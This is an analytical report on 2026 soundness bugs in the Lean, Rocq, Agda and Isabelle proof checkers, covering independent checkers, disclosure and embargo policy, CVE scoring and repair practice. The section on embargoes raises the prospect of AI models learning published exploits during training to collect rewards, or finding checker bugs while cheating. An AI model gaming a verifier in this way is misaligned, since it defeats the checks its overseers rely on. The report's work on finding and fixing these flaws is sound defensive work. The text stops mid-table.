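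If the model used the report, then an attacker can also learn from a published fix for one checker what to try against people who haven't updated. If the model did not use the report, keeping such reports private would not have prevented this proof.

### Paulson's objection to second checkers

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion on 30 July. Lean stores complete proof objects so that independent programs can check them. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He added that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

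Isabelle works without stored proof objects. It represents theorems as an abstract data type in the programming language ML, so other code can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's inference rules. Code outside the kernel translates the definition of a recursive data type into an operator on sets, takes the operator's least fixed point, and derives the data type's properties from it. Paulson admits that this is tedious for the developers, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every inference. Lean and Rocq build much of this machinery into their kernels, and Paulson blames that choice for several of their soundness bugs.

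This part of Paulson's argument fits the case well, because the missing check was in the kernel's code for nested types, one of the features the developers added to the kernel for Lean 4. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

The evidence on independent checkers is more mixed than the trailer comparison implies. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes that the OpenAI system had found. At least one of them, #14613, affected Comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone. A second checker would therefore have stopped proofs that the first one let through. This still isn't quite the example Paulson asked for, since the AI search discovered the mistakes and nanoda was only shown not to share them.

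### Where the accounts conflict

Brossard's advisory is the account that security teams were most likely to see, and it differs from the developers' account on several points.

| Point | Brossard's advisory | Lean's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable release with the fix | None as of 2 August | 4.32.2, dated 28 July |
| Affected versions | All of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0, and nightly builds up to 27 July | No full list, but 4.32.2 is the release that fixes the bug |
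| Cause | The kernel does not check that a projection names the right structure | The kernel does not check phantom parameters of nested types |
| Discovery | Gopinathan | Kumar, with Gopinathan as the reporter |
| nanoda | Accepted the proof | Accepted it only because of an unrelated bug, since fixed |

On the stable release, the postmortem of 1 August also contradicts the advisory, since it already says that new patch releases are out.

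The error about affected versions could do more harm. Brossard calls 4.31.0 the latest stable release at the time of the exploit, but the Lean Language Reference dates Lean 4.32.1 to 22 July, three days before Kumar published. Lean 4.32.1 did not have the fix, so anyone running it who compared its number with the advisory's range would have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

The age of the bug is less clear. Brossard says that it affects every earlier version of Lean 4, and he demonstrated it on 4.31.0. The Arena result confirms that 4.28.0 is affected. The developers do not say in their notes which release introduced the bug, so library maintainers have no official date for when their exposure began.

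The developers' account of the cause is more reliable than Brossard's. In the Arena's description of the test, the bad projection is "merely the payload", and the property under test is whether the checker examines the parameter. Brossard's summary fits the bug in the old nanoda better than the one in the official kernel. Someone maintaining another checker who worked only from his summary might tighten the handling of projections but leave the parameter unchecked, which could let a different ill-typed expression through.

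The disagreement over credit is mostly about what counts as discovering the bug. Kumar published the first proof that exploited it, and Gopinathan worked out what the bug was.

Brossard advised upgrading Lean and rechecking existing proofs with the patched kernel. This advice is sound but incomplete because it omits nanoda. The Lean Language Reference urges anyone who has to account for malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well. In this case, someone running both checkers would have exposed the proof by upgrading either one.

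### What the developers did next

The developers followed the first fix with a stricter one, #14582, which also covers a related case that the contributor Arthur Adjedj had raised. They then went looking for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and the search led to six more changes. The postmortem calls all of the findings programming mistakes, reachable only through metaprogramming. The Lean Language Reference later graded their severity:

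| Change | Grade in the 4.33.0 notes | Affects Comparator users? |
|---|---|---|
| #14607, more checks against free variables | Possible soundness issue | No |
| #14608, recursive definitions marked partial or unsafe | Not a known soundness issue | Not stated |
| #14609, module system | Soundness issue | No |
| #14613, type levels that may reduce to `Prop` | Soundness bug | Yes |
| #14615, type levels in inductive types | Not a soundness bug | Not stated |
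| #14616, clashes with the kernel's internal names | Soundness bug | No |

Three of the six were real soundness problems, and one of those could have defeated Comparator in the same way as Kumar's proof. The public exploit had led the developers to search for other bugs, and in the few days between the report on 28 July and the postmortem on 1 August they found several that nobody had reported.

They also made the kernel check more of its own assumptions. One of these precautions, #14631, makes it compare the structure names in two projections before treating the projections as equal. The old nanoda's error also involved structure names, but in a different check.

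The most useful change for people who check untrusted proofs is that comparator.live, the developers' public website for running Comparator, now runs nanoda on every proof by default. The developers also began tracking nanoda daily so that fixes to nanoda reach Comparator quickly. Neither measure alone would have been enough in July, since a week-old nanoda, even run by default, would still have accepted Kumar's proof.

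The longer-term project was to stop relying on testing to find missing checks. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean 4.35.0 includes `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its `--paranoid` option adds more kernels, including con-leche, which has a proof of consistency. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem states that every collection of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Since `False` has no proof in such a model, a kernel with this property cannot accept a proof of `False`, whatever data type an attacker constructs. A missing check like the one in #14576 would have made the theorem unprovable.

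The guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, and it covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. To reduce the risk from compiler and runtime bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages to get a bad proof past both kernels. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so confidence in con-leche still depends partly on the program it is meant to back up.

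The bug was still coming up in arguments about AI-written mathematics in November. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, imagines one reader who takes any paper with Lean code to be definitely correct and another who cites the soundness bug as a reason to disregard Lean verification altogether. The post disagrees with both, arguing that Lean code provides evidence, but that somebody has to run a series of tests first if the code is AI-generated, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for many of the 722 papers OpenAI had released the month before.

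## Reporting in public or under embargo

Gopinathan reported the bug behind the false Collatz disproof in a public issue, with a short proof of `False` that anyone could copy. People who find security bugs in browsers or operating systems usually tell the developers privately and agree on an embargo, a period in which only a few people know about the bug, so that the developers can fix it before attackers learn of it. For most of their history, proof assistants had almost no attackers, so the question of an embargo rarely came up.

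### Where five projects send reporters

Lean's developers take bug reports as public issues on GitHub. In his advisory of 2 August 2026, Brossard criticised the lack of a private alternative. The project had no `SECURITY.md`, the file in which a repository explains how to report vulnerabilities, and had not enabled GitHub's private reporting feature. There is no public sign that Lean has added either since. According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers promised more hardening, testing and independent checkers in the release notes for the Collatz repair, but no new way to report a bug.

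Lean's developers had already discussed private reporting in April 2023, when Böving (2023), in *Vulnerabilities*, asked somebody in charge to answer an outsider's issue about it. Sebastian Ullrich, another Lean developer, was unimpressed because the outsider's automated tool had raised identical issues in 800 other repositories. He also doubted that the tool could have found anything worse than the well-known fact that a Lean metaprogram can run any code on the user's computer. Kevin Buzzard said he marked student projects in a virtual machine for this reason. Eric Wieser thought private reporting was worth switching on even if the developers ignored the reports.

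It is unclear whether OpenAI's reports in August 2026 reached the developers privately. The Lean Language Reference credits Daniel Selsam with reporting one bug and submitting an exploit for another, but does not mention how he sent them. The notes on the two July bugs cite a public issue as well as the repair, while the August notes cite only repairs. This could mean the August reports were private, but Lean's longer release notes cite only repairs even for the July bugs, which had public issues.

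Rocq also handles soundness bugs in public. Its contributing guide covers bug reports in the section on issues, and its list of critical bugs links to public issues. For three of the six unfixed bugs on that list, the exploit field refers to the issue. Agda, a proof assistant and programming language based on type theory, goes further by labeling these bugs. On its public tracker, *Issues*, the label "false" marks proofs of the empty type (Agda's version of `False`) that don't require any option already known to be unsafe.

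Isabelle's users can report problems publicly or privately, because its README gives the address of the public mailing list and the personal addresses of Lawrence Paulson and Tobias Nipkow for reporting any problems. HOL Zero, a deliberately small checker for higher-order logic, is the only one of the five with a reward. In *HOL Zero*, Adams offers $100 for any soundness-related problem and asks users to contact his company through its website or by email. A report by email is private by default, but Adams's README does not specify how long the company would keep it private.

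### The case for reporting in public

People who use a proof checker have already relied on results it accepted, so they need to know which ones to doubt. An embargo keeps that from them, whereas it does little harm to a server's owner if nobody attacks the server before it is patched. Brossard argues that any Lean proofs used as evidence for Common Criteria certification would need rechecking with a patched kernel. Common Criteria is a standard for certifying security products, and its highest level requires mathematical proof. Brossard gives no example of a product certified using Lean proofs, but certifiers do pay attention to such bugs. In a message to the Isabelle mailing list, Kubota quotes Nipkow as writing in 2015 that an inconsistency in Isabelle had "certification agencies" worried.

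Users need to know which versions are affected and whether their own way of checking is at risk. A notice that explains this without including a working proof of `False` would serve most of them equally well. Someone who maintains another checker and wants to test it would need the exploit, but the developers could send it to that person directly.

Advocates of public reports also point to how fast repairs arrive, since secrecy achieves almost nothing if a repair takes an afternoon. Lean's developers pushed the Collatz fix within an hour. For the string-slicing flaw, according to Trail of Bits, a fix for the memory problem was open about 90 minutes after the report. In 2009, when a user posted an apparent proof on Agda's mailing list that all functions are injective, Sicard-Ramírez (2009) replied in *Proof of False* that the developers had fixed the bug three hours earlier.

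Public reporting speeds up repair when the bug is a programming mistake, because everybody agrees what the code should have done, but not when the repair changes what users may write. The Isabelle inconsistency came from definitions that could depend on each other in a circle, through a new type and an overloaded constant. Publicity did not speed up its repair. Nipkow complained that a solution, with code, had been "on the table for a year", during which people argued in public about whether the flaw was really an inconsistency.

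Ordinary users also do not have a merged fix until it reaches a stable release. Trail of Bits published its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 9 September 2026, when the repair was in a release candidate and every stable version up to 4.33.1 still had the flaw. The stable release followed five days later. The harm was small because the axiom audit exposes the trick, but a kernel bug published on the same schedule would have left users with no stable version to move to.

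The third argument for working in public is that it leads to better repairs. After the first Collatz fix, a contributor from outside the core team raised a related case that led to a stricter fix. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* likewise argues that a small closed group is more likely to overlook legitimate uses that a patch would break, and that it cannot use the automated tests that run on public patches. This is a strong reason to repair a proof checker in public, because the checker must keep accepting millions of lines of valid proofs.

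The Linux project nevertheless keeps the reproducer, the file that triggers the bug, private and publishes only the fix and a description. Lean could do the same, but it would get less protection. Most of the July and August repairs add a missing check to Lean's kernel, so anyone who reads the patch can see what the old kernel let through. An OpenAI agent turned Selsam's report of #14806 into working exploits, and anyone with a comparable model could probably do the same from a published patch. Withholding the reproducer would mainly stop people who could not write an exploit themselves.

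Finally, errors in a kernel's logical rules do not leak passwords, but some soundness bugs are also memory errors, which can do more harm. The Rocq list includes three fixed bugs that allowed arbitrary code execution. As Ullrich's remark suggests, such a bug adds little risk for somebody who already builds a stranger's Lean project outside a sandbox. It would matter a lot to somebody who reads only export files, because reading them is not supposed to run the author's code.

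### The case for an embargo

The main argument for secrecy is that a published proof of `False` makes cheating easy. The difficult part is already done, and a cheat only has to append the theorem that a prize or a customer requires. Brossard's demonstration for the Collatz bug runs with two commands.

The tool works only against people who run an old checker, though. People who judge untrusted proofs can upgrade on the day of the release, and there are far fewer of them than people who write proofs. No one has reported a real attack. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) lists public exploit code for the opaque-value bug, #14484, but no known exploitation, and estimates a 0.1% chance of exploitation within 30 days. This evidence is weak, since such services look for attack traffic and public reports of attacks. A bogus lemma in somebody's repository generates no traffic, and its author is unlikely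 to report it.

The newer worry is that AI systems in training could learn a published exploit and use it to collect rewards. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company's models found all the bugs it reported in a deliberate search, or found some of them while cheating during training. If they found some while cheating, they didn't need a public issue to learn those exploits.

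A week's embargo would do little to keep an exploit out of training data, because the exploit becomes public when the embargo ends and any model trained on web text after that can learn it. Withholding it permanently would conflict with how the projects test their checkers. The release that repaired #14807 also contained a new test based on OpenAI's exploit, and many entries on Rocq's list similarly point to a test file. Developers who train models would do better to update their own checkers and run more than one. A short embargo does help against a model with web access, which could otherwise read a new issue and use the bug the same day.

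An embargo helps users who patch late only if someone tells them about the bug during it, so that they can prepare. Fedora, a Linux distribution, took six weeks to ship a repaired Rocq for one bug, from 24 August, when Vasilev (2026) opened the ticket, to 6 October, when it was closed. A seven-day embargo that excludes Fedora's packager would only delay the start of those six weeks. Late patching is therefore a reason to give early warning to a known list of people, but no proof assistant project is known to keep such a list.

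### What Linux and Wasmtime do

Linux kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as they have it. A reporter or an affected party can ask them to wait up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, but they agree only to allow coordination of testing and large rollouts. This embargo period starts when a robust fix is ready. On the separate mailing list where Linux distributions coordinate, it starts with the first message, even if nobody has a fix yet.

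The disclosure deadline for a soundness bug should be counted from the report, not the fix. The choice hardly matters when a repair takes an hour, but with a repair like Isabelle's, counting from the fix could have left users unaware of the bug for a year while they went on publishing results.

Linux now also requires anybody who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. An embargo would protect nobody, because in the security team's experience several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The version 6.9 edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* had the same seven-day limit but not this rule.

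Nearly every notable Lean bug of the summer would fall under it, including the string flaw, which Trail of Bits came across while using GPT-5.6. Judging by their timing, Kumar's proof and the nanoda bug report may be an example of the simultaneous discovery that Linux describes, but they are only one case.

The developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, had a similar discussion in May 2026. They announce each security release three days in advance, without details, so that users can prepare. In *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?*, Schneidereit (2026) asked whether to shorten this notice to one day or drop it. Alex Crichton was tempted to drop it, because anyone who sees the notice could use a language model to find the bug in the code, but he was wary of Wasmtime being the first project to do this.

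Schneidereit then suggested replacing the public announcement with a private one to anyone with a plausible production use. Chris Fallin agreed but warned that a permanent list tends to grow. Schneidereit proposed requiring members to restate their case periodically and removing those who didn't reply. The discussion ended without a decision.

Crichton objected to the public hint, and nobody in the thread proposed giving up private handling. So the Wasmtime developers responded to AI by considering more secrecy, while the Linux developers chose to require less. Linux's reasoning suits Lean better at present, because so many people are running capable models on Lean's kernel. But a short private list would be useful for bugs that get past several checkers. It would need to include only the maintainers of the external checkers, whoever runs comparator.live, and the organisers of competitions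 with prize money.

### CVE entries for Lean and Rocq

The Collatz bug had no CVE when Brossard wrote his advisory, and he asked for one. A CVE gives a vulnerability a number that security tools, Linux distributions and company policies use. The projects did not assign these numbers themselves. VulnCheck, a security company with authority to issue them, reserved one for the Collatz bug on 10 August and published it on 20 August, according to Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026). Publication came 23 days after the repair.

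More entries followed on 24 August, several of them for Rocq. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a fault in Rocq's check that recursive definitions terminate. When definitions called one another, Rocq examined only the calls that each made to itself. It could therefore accept a definition that never terminates, which yields a number equal to its own successor. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the fault's number and date.

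| Entry | Fault | Repair, according to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72844 | Lean, unchecked argument in a nested type (#14576) | 4.32.2 |
| CVE-2026-72711 | Lean, unclosed opaque value (#14484) | 4.32.2, although Lean had released it in 4.32.1 |
| CVE-2026-72703 | Rocq, calls between recursive definitions | 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72704 | Rocq, a second definition inherits an unverified termination argument | Proposed but not merged |
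| CVE-2026-72705 | Rocq, recursive calls through a function's arguments | 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72714 | Rocq, a constraint on type levels lost after a module closes | None |

The two entries without a released repair are OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* and *CVE-2026-72714*. The exploit for the first needs two additional axioms, which an audit should reveal. The exploit for the second needs none, and Rocq's audit reports the bogus proof as free of assumptions. A Rocq user who reads the second entry learns that the audit cannot be trusted on this point but has no repaired version to upgrade to.

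VulnCheck's advisories credit Brossard alongside the original finders, so the push for these entries seems to have come largely from him. Max and Thomas, who made the bet about hidden exploits, also want soundness bugs to get CVEs. One benefit was immediate, since Fedora's ticket for CVE-2026-72705 also dates from 24 August. The entries also record details that readers couldn't infer from version numbers alone. For example, Lean 4.33.0-rc1 still had the Collatz bug, even though the lower-numbered 4.32.2 had the fix.

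### Scoring a logical error

CVE entries usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. The scorer answers eight questions about an attack, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Brossard scored the Collatz bug under version 3.1 of the system:

| Question | Brossard's answer | Weight | Does it suit a soundness bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local, since the victim must build or check the project | 0.55 | Poorly. People can rely on a theorem without running anything |
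| Complexity | Low, since the exploit works every time | 0.77 | Yes |
| Privileges needed | None, since anyone can publish Lean code | 0.85 | Yes |
| User interaction | Required, since the victim must build or check the project | 0.62 | Poorly. Checking proofs is what the program is for |
| Scope | Changed, since other systems rely on the proofs | Changes the formula | Yes, but the answer is debatable |
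| Confidentiality | No effect | 0 | Yes |
| Integrity | High, since any statement becomes provable | 0.56 | Partly. It ignores whether another check would catch the proof |
| Availability | No effect | 0 | Yes |

With these weights, the calculation is:

```
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.99
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83
Score          = 1.08 × (3.99 + 1.83) = 6.29, rounded up to 6.3
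```

Brossard gave the result as 7.1, which counts as high severity. His own answers produce 6.3, which is medium.

The answer on scope matters most for a proof checker, because it determines whether harm to people who use the theorem counts. If Brossard had answered "unchanged", the impact would be 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the score would be 5.5. In its advisory of the same title as Lutra Security's record, VulnCheck scores the bug under the newer version 4.0, which has separate questions about harm to other systems, and answers that there is none. Brossard's view is more convincing, because the damage from a wrong theorem happens outside Lean, when somebody relies on it to ship the software or pay the prize.

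For #14484, OffSeq lists two scores from VulnCheck, 6.8 under version 4.0 of the scoring system and 6.3 under version 3.1. The two versions use different formulas, so the 6.8 does not mean that VulnCheck considered the bug worse than a 6.3.

The bigger problem is that CVSS leaves out what a bug adds to the means an attacker already had. Lean's developers judged in the Lean Language Reference that #14484 created no new attack vector. That judgement and the score of 6.8 can both be right, because the score measures only what an attacker can do with the bug. VulnCheck also gives a single 6.8 to an unfixed Rocq bug that hides an unsafe setting from the axiom audit. The rating from Rocq's developers depends on whether the user runs coqchk, so users can tell from it what to do. CVSS also doesn't account for an honest author who triggers a bug by accident.

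The catalogue's weakness categories fit just as loosely. VulnCheck files the Rocq audit bug under "insufficient logging" and the termination bug under "always-incorrect control flow". These labels describe the code well enough, but someone searching the catalogue for programs that accept false theorems would find neither bug.

A CVE is therefore worth having for its number and its list of versions. The score should not decide how quickly anybody acts.

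### Choosing a channel

Brossard was right that Lean needed a private channel, although the Collatz bug is a poor example of why. Kumar's exploit was public before anybody diagnosed it, so there was nothing left to keep secret. A private channel matters when someone has a working exploit that nobody else has seen.

The drawback is the many poor reports that Ullrich expected. Most reports to the Linux security team turn out to be ordinary bugs, so the team publishes a threat model, a statement of which attacks the software is supposed to withstand. Rust's *Security policy* similarly excludes attacks that come from compiling a malicious project, and the Rust team decides case by case whether a soundness bug in the compiler counts as a vulnerability. Lean could exclude bugs like #14484 on the same grounds, but not bugs that survive export, because its developers recommend Comparator for exactly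 the proofs that would exploit them. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 already sort bugs this way.

The table below is a proposal based on these arguments, not the policy of any project. It separates the notice and the repair from the exploit because users need the notice and the repair quickly, and few need the exploit. If an AI model found the bug, the developers should publish the repair as soon as it works, even if the table allows them to wait, because somebody else has probably found the bug too.

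| Kind of bug | Who is exposed | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit already public, as with the Collatz proof | Everyone on an affected version | Public issue | None |
| Works only inside the kernel's process, as with #14484 | People who build a stranger's project and trust the ordinary check | Public issue | None |
| Shows up in the axiom audit and corrupts no memory | People who skip the audit or permit the extra axiom | Public issue | None |
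| Survives export, but external checkers reject it, as with #14806 | People who check untrusted proofs with the official kernel alone | Private report to the developers | None for notice and repair. Exploit one week after the stable release |
| Survives export and passes an external checker, as with #14807 | Most people who check untrusted proofs | Private report to the developers of every affected checker | Up to 7 days after the report, or 14 if a checker still lacks a repair. Exploit one week after the last repair |
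| Ordinary source text triggers it, as with CVE-2026-72705 | Honest authors as well | Private report, then a public notice naming the feature to avoid | Notice within a day or two. Exploit one week after the stable release |
| Corrupts memory when a checker reads an export file | Anyone who checks a stranger's file, and their computer | Private report to the developers | Up to 7 days after the report. Exploit one week after the stable release |
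| No agreed repair, as with Isabelle's circular definitions | Everyone who relies on the feature | Private report, then a public notice | Notice within 14 days of the report, with or without a repair |

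## Repairing the checker without breaking valid proofs

Most soundness bugs occur because the kernel is missing a check, so the core of a repair is often a few lines of code. Lean's developers wrote those lines for the Collatz bug, #14577, in an hour. The rest of the work takes longer because the new check has to catch slightly different malformed proofs without rejecting valid ones that people may have spent years writing.

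The repairs that Lean's and Rocq's developers have documented suggest six steps:

1. Add the missing check, and keep it simple enough to release quickly.
2. Add the exploit to the test suite, so that a later change can't reopen the gap unnoticed. The tests should also include unusual valid proofs. Debian's *guard.v*, a copy of one of Coq's test files, contains an odd recursive definition that the checker has to go on accepting.
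3. Look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and in other checkers.
4. Run the main libraries through the repaired checker. If it rejects a proof, somebody has to find out whether the proof depended on the bug or the new check is too strict.
5. Release the repair, without waiting for the next regular version if that is weeks away. Lean's August repairs came out in 4.33.1, a patch release, 24 days before 4.34.0.
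6. Backport the repair, which means copying it to older versions that people still use. In April 2014 Maxime Dénès corrected a fault in Coq's treatment of infinite data, and a day later he had copied the correction to four older versions, according to Coq's list of critical bugs. Coq 8.7.2 repaired a fault in compiled evaluation that had affected every release since 8.5, and the developers copied that repair to the 8.5 and 8.6 branches as well.

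### Incomplete first patches

The Collatz repair needed a second round. Lean requires a data type to keep its parameters the same throughout its own declaration. Inside the declaration of `Tree α`, for example, the type may appear as `Tree α` but not as `Tree (List α)`. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), the kernel could miss violations of this rule in two places: inside an expression that disappears when the kernel simplifies it, and in the arguments that the kernel drops when it rewrites a nested type, like the label 7 in the `Chain` example.

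#14577 made the kernel check that the dropped arguments were well typed. But an argument can be well typed and still contain a forbidden `Tree (List α)`, so #14582 made the kernel reject such occurrences wherever they are. Nobody had derived `False` from the remaining gap, and the developers could therefore release the simple repair on 28 July and the stricter one on 21 August. The stricter rule cost ordinary users nothing. As the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) explain, the front end already enforced it, so it affects only declarations that somebody sends straight to the kernel.

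The repair for #14807 corrected the function `is_prop` but left a copy of the faulty code in place. The kernel's code for inductive types contained the old version written out in full instead of calling `is_prop`, despite a comment in the same file that the code should use that function. #14843 corrected the copy. Both changes went out in 4.33.1, so no stable release had only one of them.

Coq's developers took far longer to repair template polymorphism. Four entries in their list of critical bugs date from the code change that introduced it on 23 May 2006. They repaired the case in which two parameters share a level in October 2011, and corrected a wrong variable index in January 2014. Gaëtan Gilbert then found other ways to create constraints that Coq failed to record. The developers repaired this more general fault in August 2019, but by November Gilbert had found a variant that the repair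 did not catch. The 2011 patch had fixed only the known example, so the general cause remained for almost eight more years.

### Checking what the kernel generates

Some of Lean's August changes guard against faults that nobody has found yet. #14808 is the most interesting because it checks something that the kernel itself produces. For every inductive data type, the kernel generates a recursor, the principle behind induction and recursion on that type, together with rules for computing with it. For the natural numbers, the recursor takes a starting value `z` and a step function `s`. The step function receives a number n and the result for n, and returns the result for n + 1:

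```
rec z s 0       = z
rec z s (n + 1) = s n (rec z s n)
```

The kernel used to install recursors and their rules without rechecking them, presumably because its own code had just built them. The exploits for #14806, the bug in the equality cache, made it build a recursor whose type and rule disagreed. Translated to the natural numbers, the type of `s` still called for two inputs, but the rule supplied only one:

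```
rec z s (n + 1) = s n
```

The right-hand side is still well-typed, as a function that still needs its second input, so a check that it has some type would let it pass. But the recursor is supposed to return a result for n + 1, and this function is not one. #14808 checks that each rule gives a result of the declared type, and it also type-checks the whole recursor.

The new check rejects only declarations that were already malformed, so it doesn't break valid proofs. It would probably have stopped the #14806 exploits even with the faulty cache in place, but this isn't certain because the check relies on the same kernel to compare the two types.

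Other precautions can inconvenience people. #14849 limits each whole number in the kernel to 128 MB, enough for more than 300 million decimal digits. Without a limit, a short proof could make the kernel fill the computer's memory. The limit also keeps calculations in the range where the arithmetic library has been used extensively. The developers expected a few legitimate calculations might need more, so users can raise the limit with an environment variable. People who build Lean from source with an old version of the GMP library now get an error at configuration time, but they can switch to Lean's own arithmetic.

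### Coq's termination check, 2013 to 2014

The choice is harder when a repair forbids something that people legitimately use. Coq's guard checker, which is part of the kernel, accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call is on a structurally smaller argument. Without this rule, a function that never returns could have any result type, including `False`.

In December 2013 Schepler, Dénès and Arthur Azevedo de Amorim found that the guard checker let them disprove propositional extensionality, the axiom that two statements are equal whenever each implies the other. The axiom isn't part of Coq's logic, but users can assume it, and it was assumed in Coq's own library of sets.

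Dénès soon wrote a version for Agda that shows the problem clearly. His example has a data type `Box` with one constructor, `wrap`, which takes a function from the empty type to `Box`. The function `x` inside `wrap x` rightly counts as smaller than `wrap x`. If the type of such functions is equal to `Box`, a program can also treat `x` as a `Box`. In Coq, this equality follows from propositional extensionality, since both types are true statements. The checker still counted the converted `x` as smaller than the original box. But an equality between types implies nothing about the size of their values, so the converted `x` could be the original box, in which case the recursion never ends.

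The developers disagreed about what was at fault. Nobody had proved `False` in plain Coq, so one could conclude that the axiom was false there. In the same discussion, Thorsten Altenkirch took a similar view of the Agda version, arguing that Agda's `rewrite` feature is incompatible with univalence, a related axiom that makes equivalent types equal. Dénès (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, blamed the checker for defining "smaller" wrongly for pattern matching on dependent types (types that mention values).

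In February 2014 Dénès announced a second paradox, this time with coinductive types, which describe possibly infinite data. He was not sure whether it was an implementation bug or something more fundamental. Andreas Abel then reproduced the paradox in Agda, remarking that the Agda mechanism involved "was never sound anyway". Dénès (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, took Abel's version as a sign that the problem went beyond Coq's implementation.

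Coq's list of critical bugs later described the original conflict as "not a bug per se but an incompatibility discovered late". This understates the problem because, according to the same entry, the Sets library had been inconsistent since it appeared in version 6.1, so anyone who imported its axiom could in principle have proved anything.

Dénès had a patch by early January 2014, but it was hard to write one that still accepted legitimate recursion on dependently typed data. Coq 8.4pl4 therefore came out that spring with a warning instead of a repair. Coq's *Changes from V8.4pl3 to V8.4pl4* (2014) opened by stating that Coq's logic was inconsistent with the axiom, and linked to two test files for details. The list dates the repair to 28 October.

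The repair uses an annotation that Coq's pattern matches already carried. This annotation determines how the type of a match changes from branch to branch, as *A relaxation of Coq's guard condition* (Boutillier, 2012) explains. Since the repair, it also determines whether the result of a match may count as smaller. If the annotation allows the result to be of any type, as in the paradox, the checker discards the information about size. If it specifies a list, the checker keeps that information, because every branch still returns a list. According to Dénès (2014), in *list equality decision procedure fails termination check*, the checker therefore still accepts much ordinary code. Rocq's changelog for 8.5beta1 nevertheless warned that the change might break recursive programs that use dependent types heavily, without naming any.

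Agda's developers chose a blunter rule. Jesper Cockx made the termination checker require that an argument's type already be a data type before any pattern matching. This excluded functions whose second input is, for example, a number or a list depending on the first, and users had to split such functions by hand. A mistake in Cockx's patch also made the checker reject much more than he intended with the `--without-K` option on. Brent Yorgey's procedure for testing whether two lists are equal no longer passed.

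Cockx fixed the mistake in the development version by late June 2014. Dénès still doubted that the rule covered the whole problem, because an equality between two data types can also change sizes. Agda's repair rejected valid programs and may also have been too weak.

### Isabelle's circular definitions

Isabelle had a comparable dispute over definitions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published an analysis of it in 2015. Their example relies on the fact that Isabelle lets a user declare a constant first and define it later:

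1. Declare a truth value c, without a definition.
2. Define a type T whose elements are "true" and c.
3. Define c as the statement that T has more than one element.

If c is true, then T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, then T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle already rejected constants defined in terms of each other, but it didn't detect this cycle, which passes through the definition of T.

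People argued over whether this was really an inconsistency, as Nipkow's complaint about the delay indicates. *Foundational Extensible Corecursion* (2015), a paper by Isabelle users, concedes in a footnote that Isabelle's basic mechanism for definitions had "critical bugs". "Critical bugs" is the more useful description for someone relying on a proof, because the three steps yield `False` without any axiom that the user chose to add.

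The 2016 release of Isabelle tracks dependencies through types as well as constants. Authors must now add a keyword to any type definition that depends on overloaded constants, which have different definitions at different types. Adding a keyword is a small edit compared with rewriting a recursive program, and it is easier to require across a whole library.

### A checker without a specification

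*Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) traces the changes to Coq's guard checker since Christine Paulin-Mohring's first version in 1994. Pierre Boutillier relaxed it in 2012, Dénès restricted it in 2014, and Hugo Herbelin restricted it further in 2022 and then relaxed it in 2024. It now has about 1,000 lines of code by several contributors and no exact specification. Anyone repairing it therefore has to decide what the rule should be, whereas for #14576 Lean's developers could enforce a rule they already had.

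Each relaxation lets people write programs more naturally, but it can also reopen a soundness gap. Herbelin's 2024 change made nested recursive functions easier to write by giving special treatment to uniform parameters, which stay the same from call to call. VulnCheck traces CVE-2026-72703, the bug involving calls between recursive definitions, to Coq 8.20 and to the function that looks for uniform parameters, which wrongly counted some changing parameters as uniform. Herbelin's change therefore very likely introduced the bug. Yann Leray's repair in Rocq 9.2.0 closed three separate reports about uniform parameters.

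Rocq 9.1 had already corrected at least three other faults in the guard checker, and such corrections can break proofs written in good faith. MetaRocq formalises Rocq's type theory in Rocq and includes a verified type checker. The release notes for its *v1.4 9.0.1* mention fixes made necessary by corrections to the guard checker, including one to a "proof using a hole in the guard checker". Nothing suggests that MetaRocq's developers exploited the hole deliberately. They were able to repair the proof, but the case shows that expert users can depend on a soundness bug by accident.

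Lean's kernel has no guard checker. As Tan and Forster note, Lean represents recursive functions in the kernel by recursors, so its front end has to translate them into that form before the kernel checks the result.

### Bugs that stay open

These are the six unfixed bugs on Coq's list:

| Unfixed bug | Present since | What an exploit needs | Does coqchk share the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow in compiled evaluation | 8.1 | A very large number of arguments or nested definitions | No |
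| Memory corruption from ill-typed terms | 8.1 | Unsafe tactics and a carefully built corruption | No |
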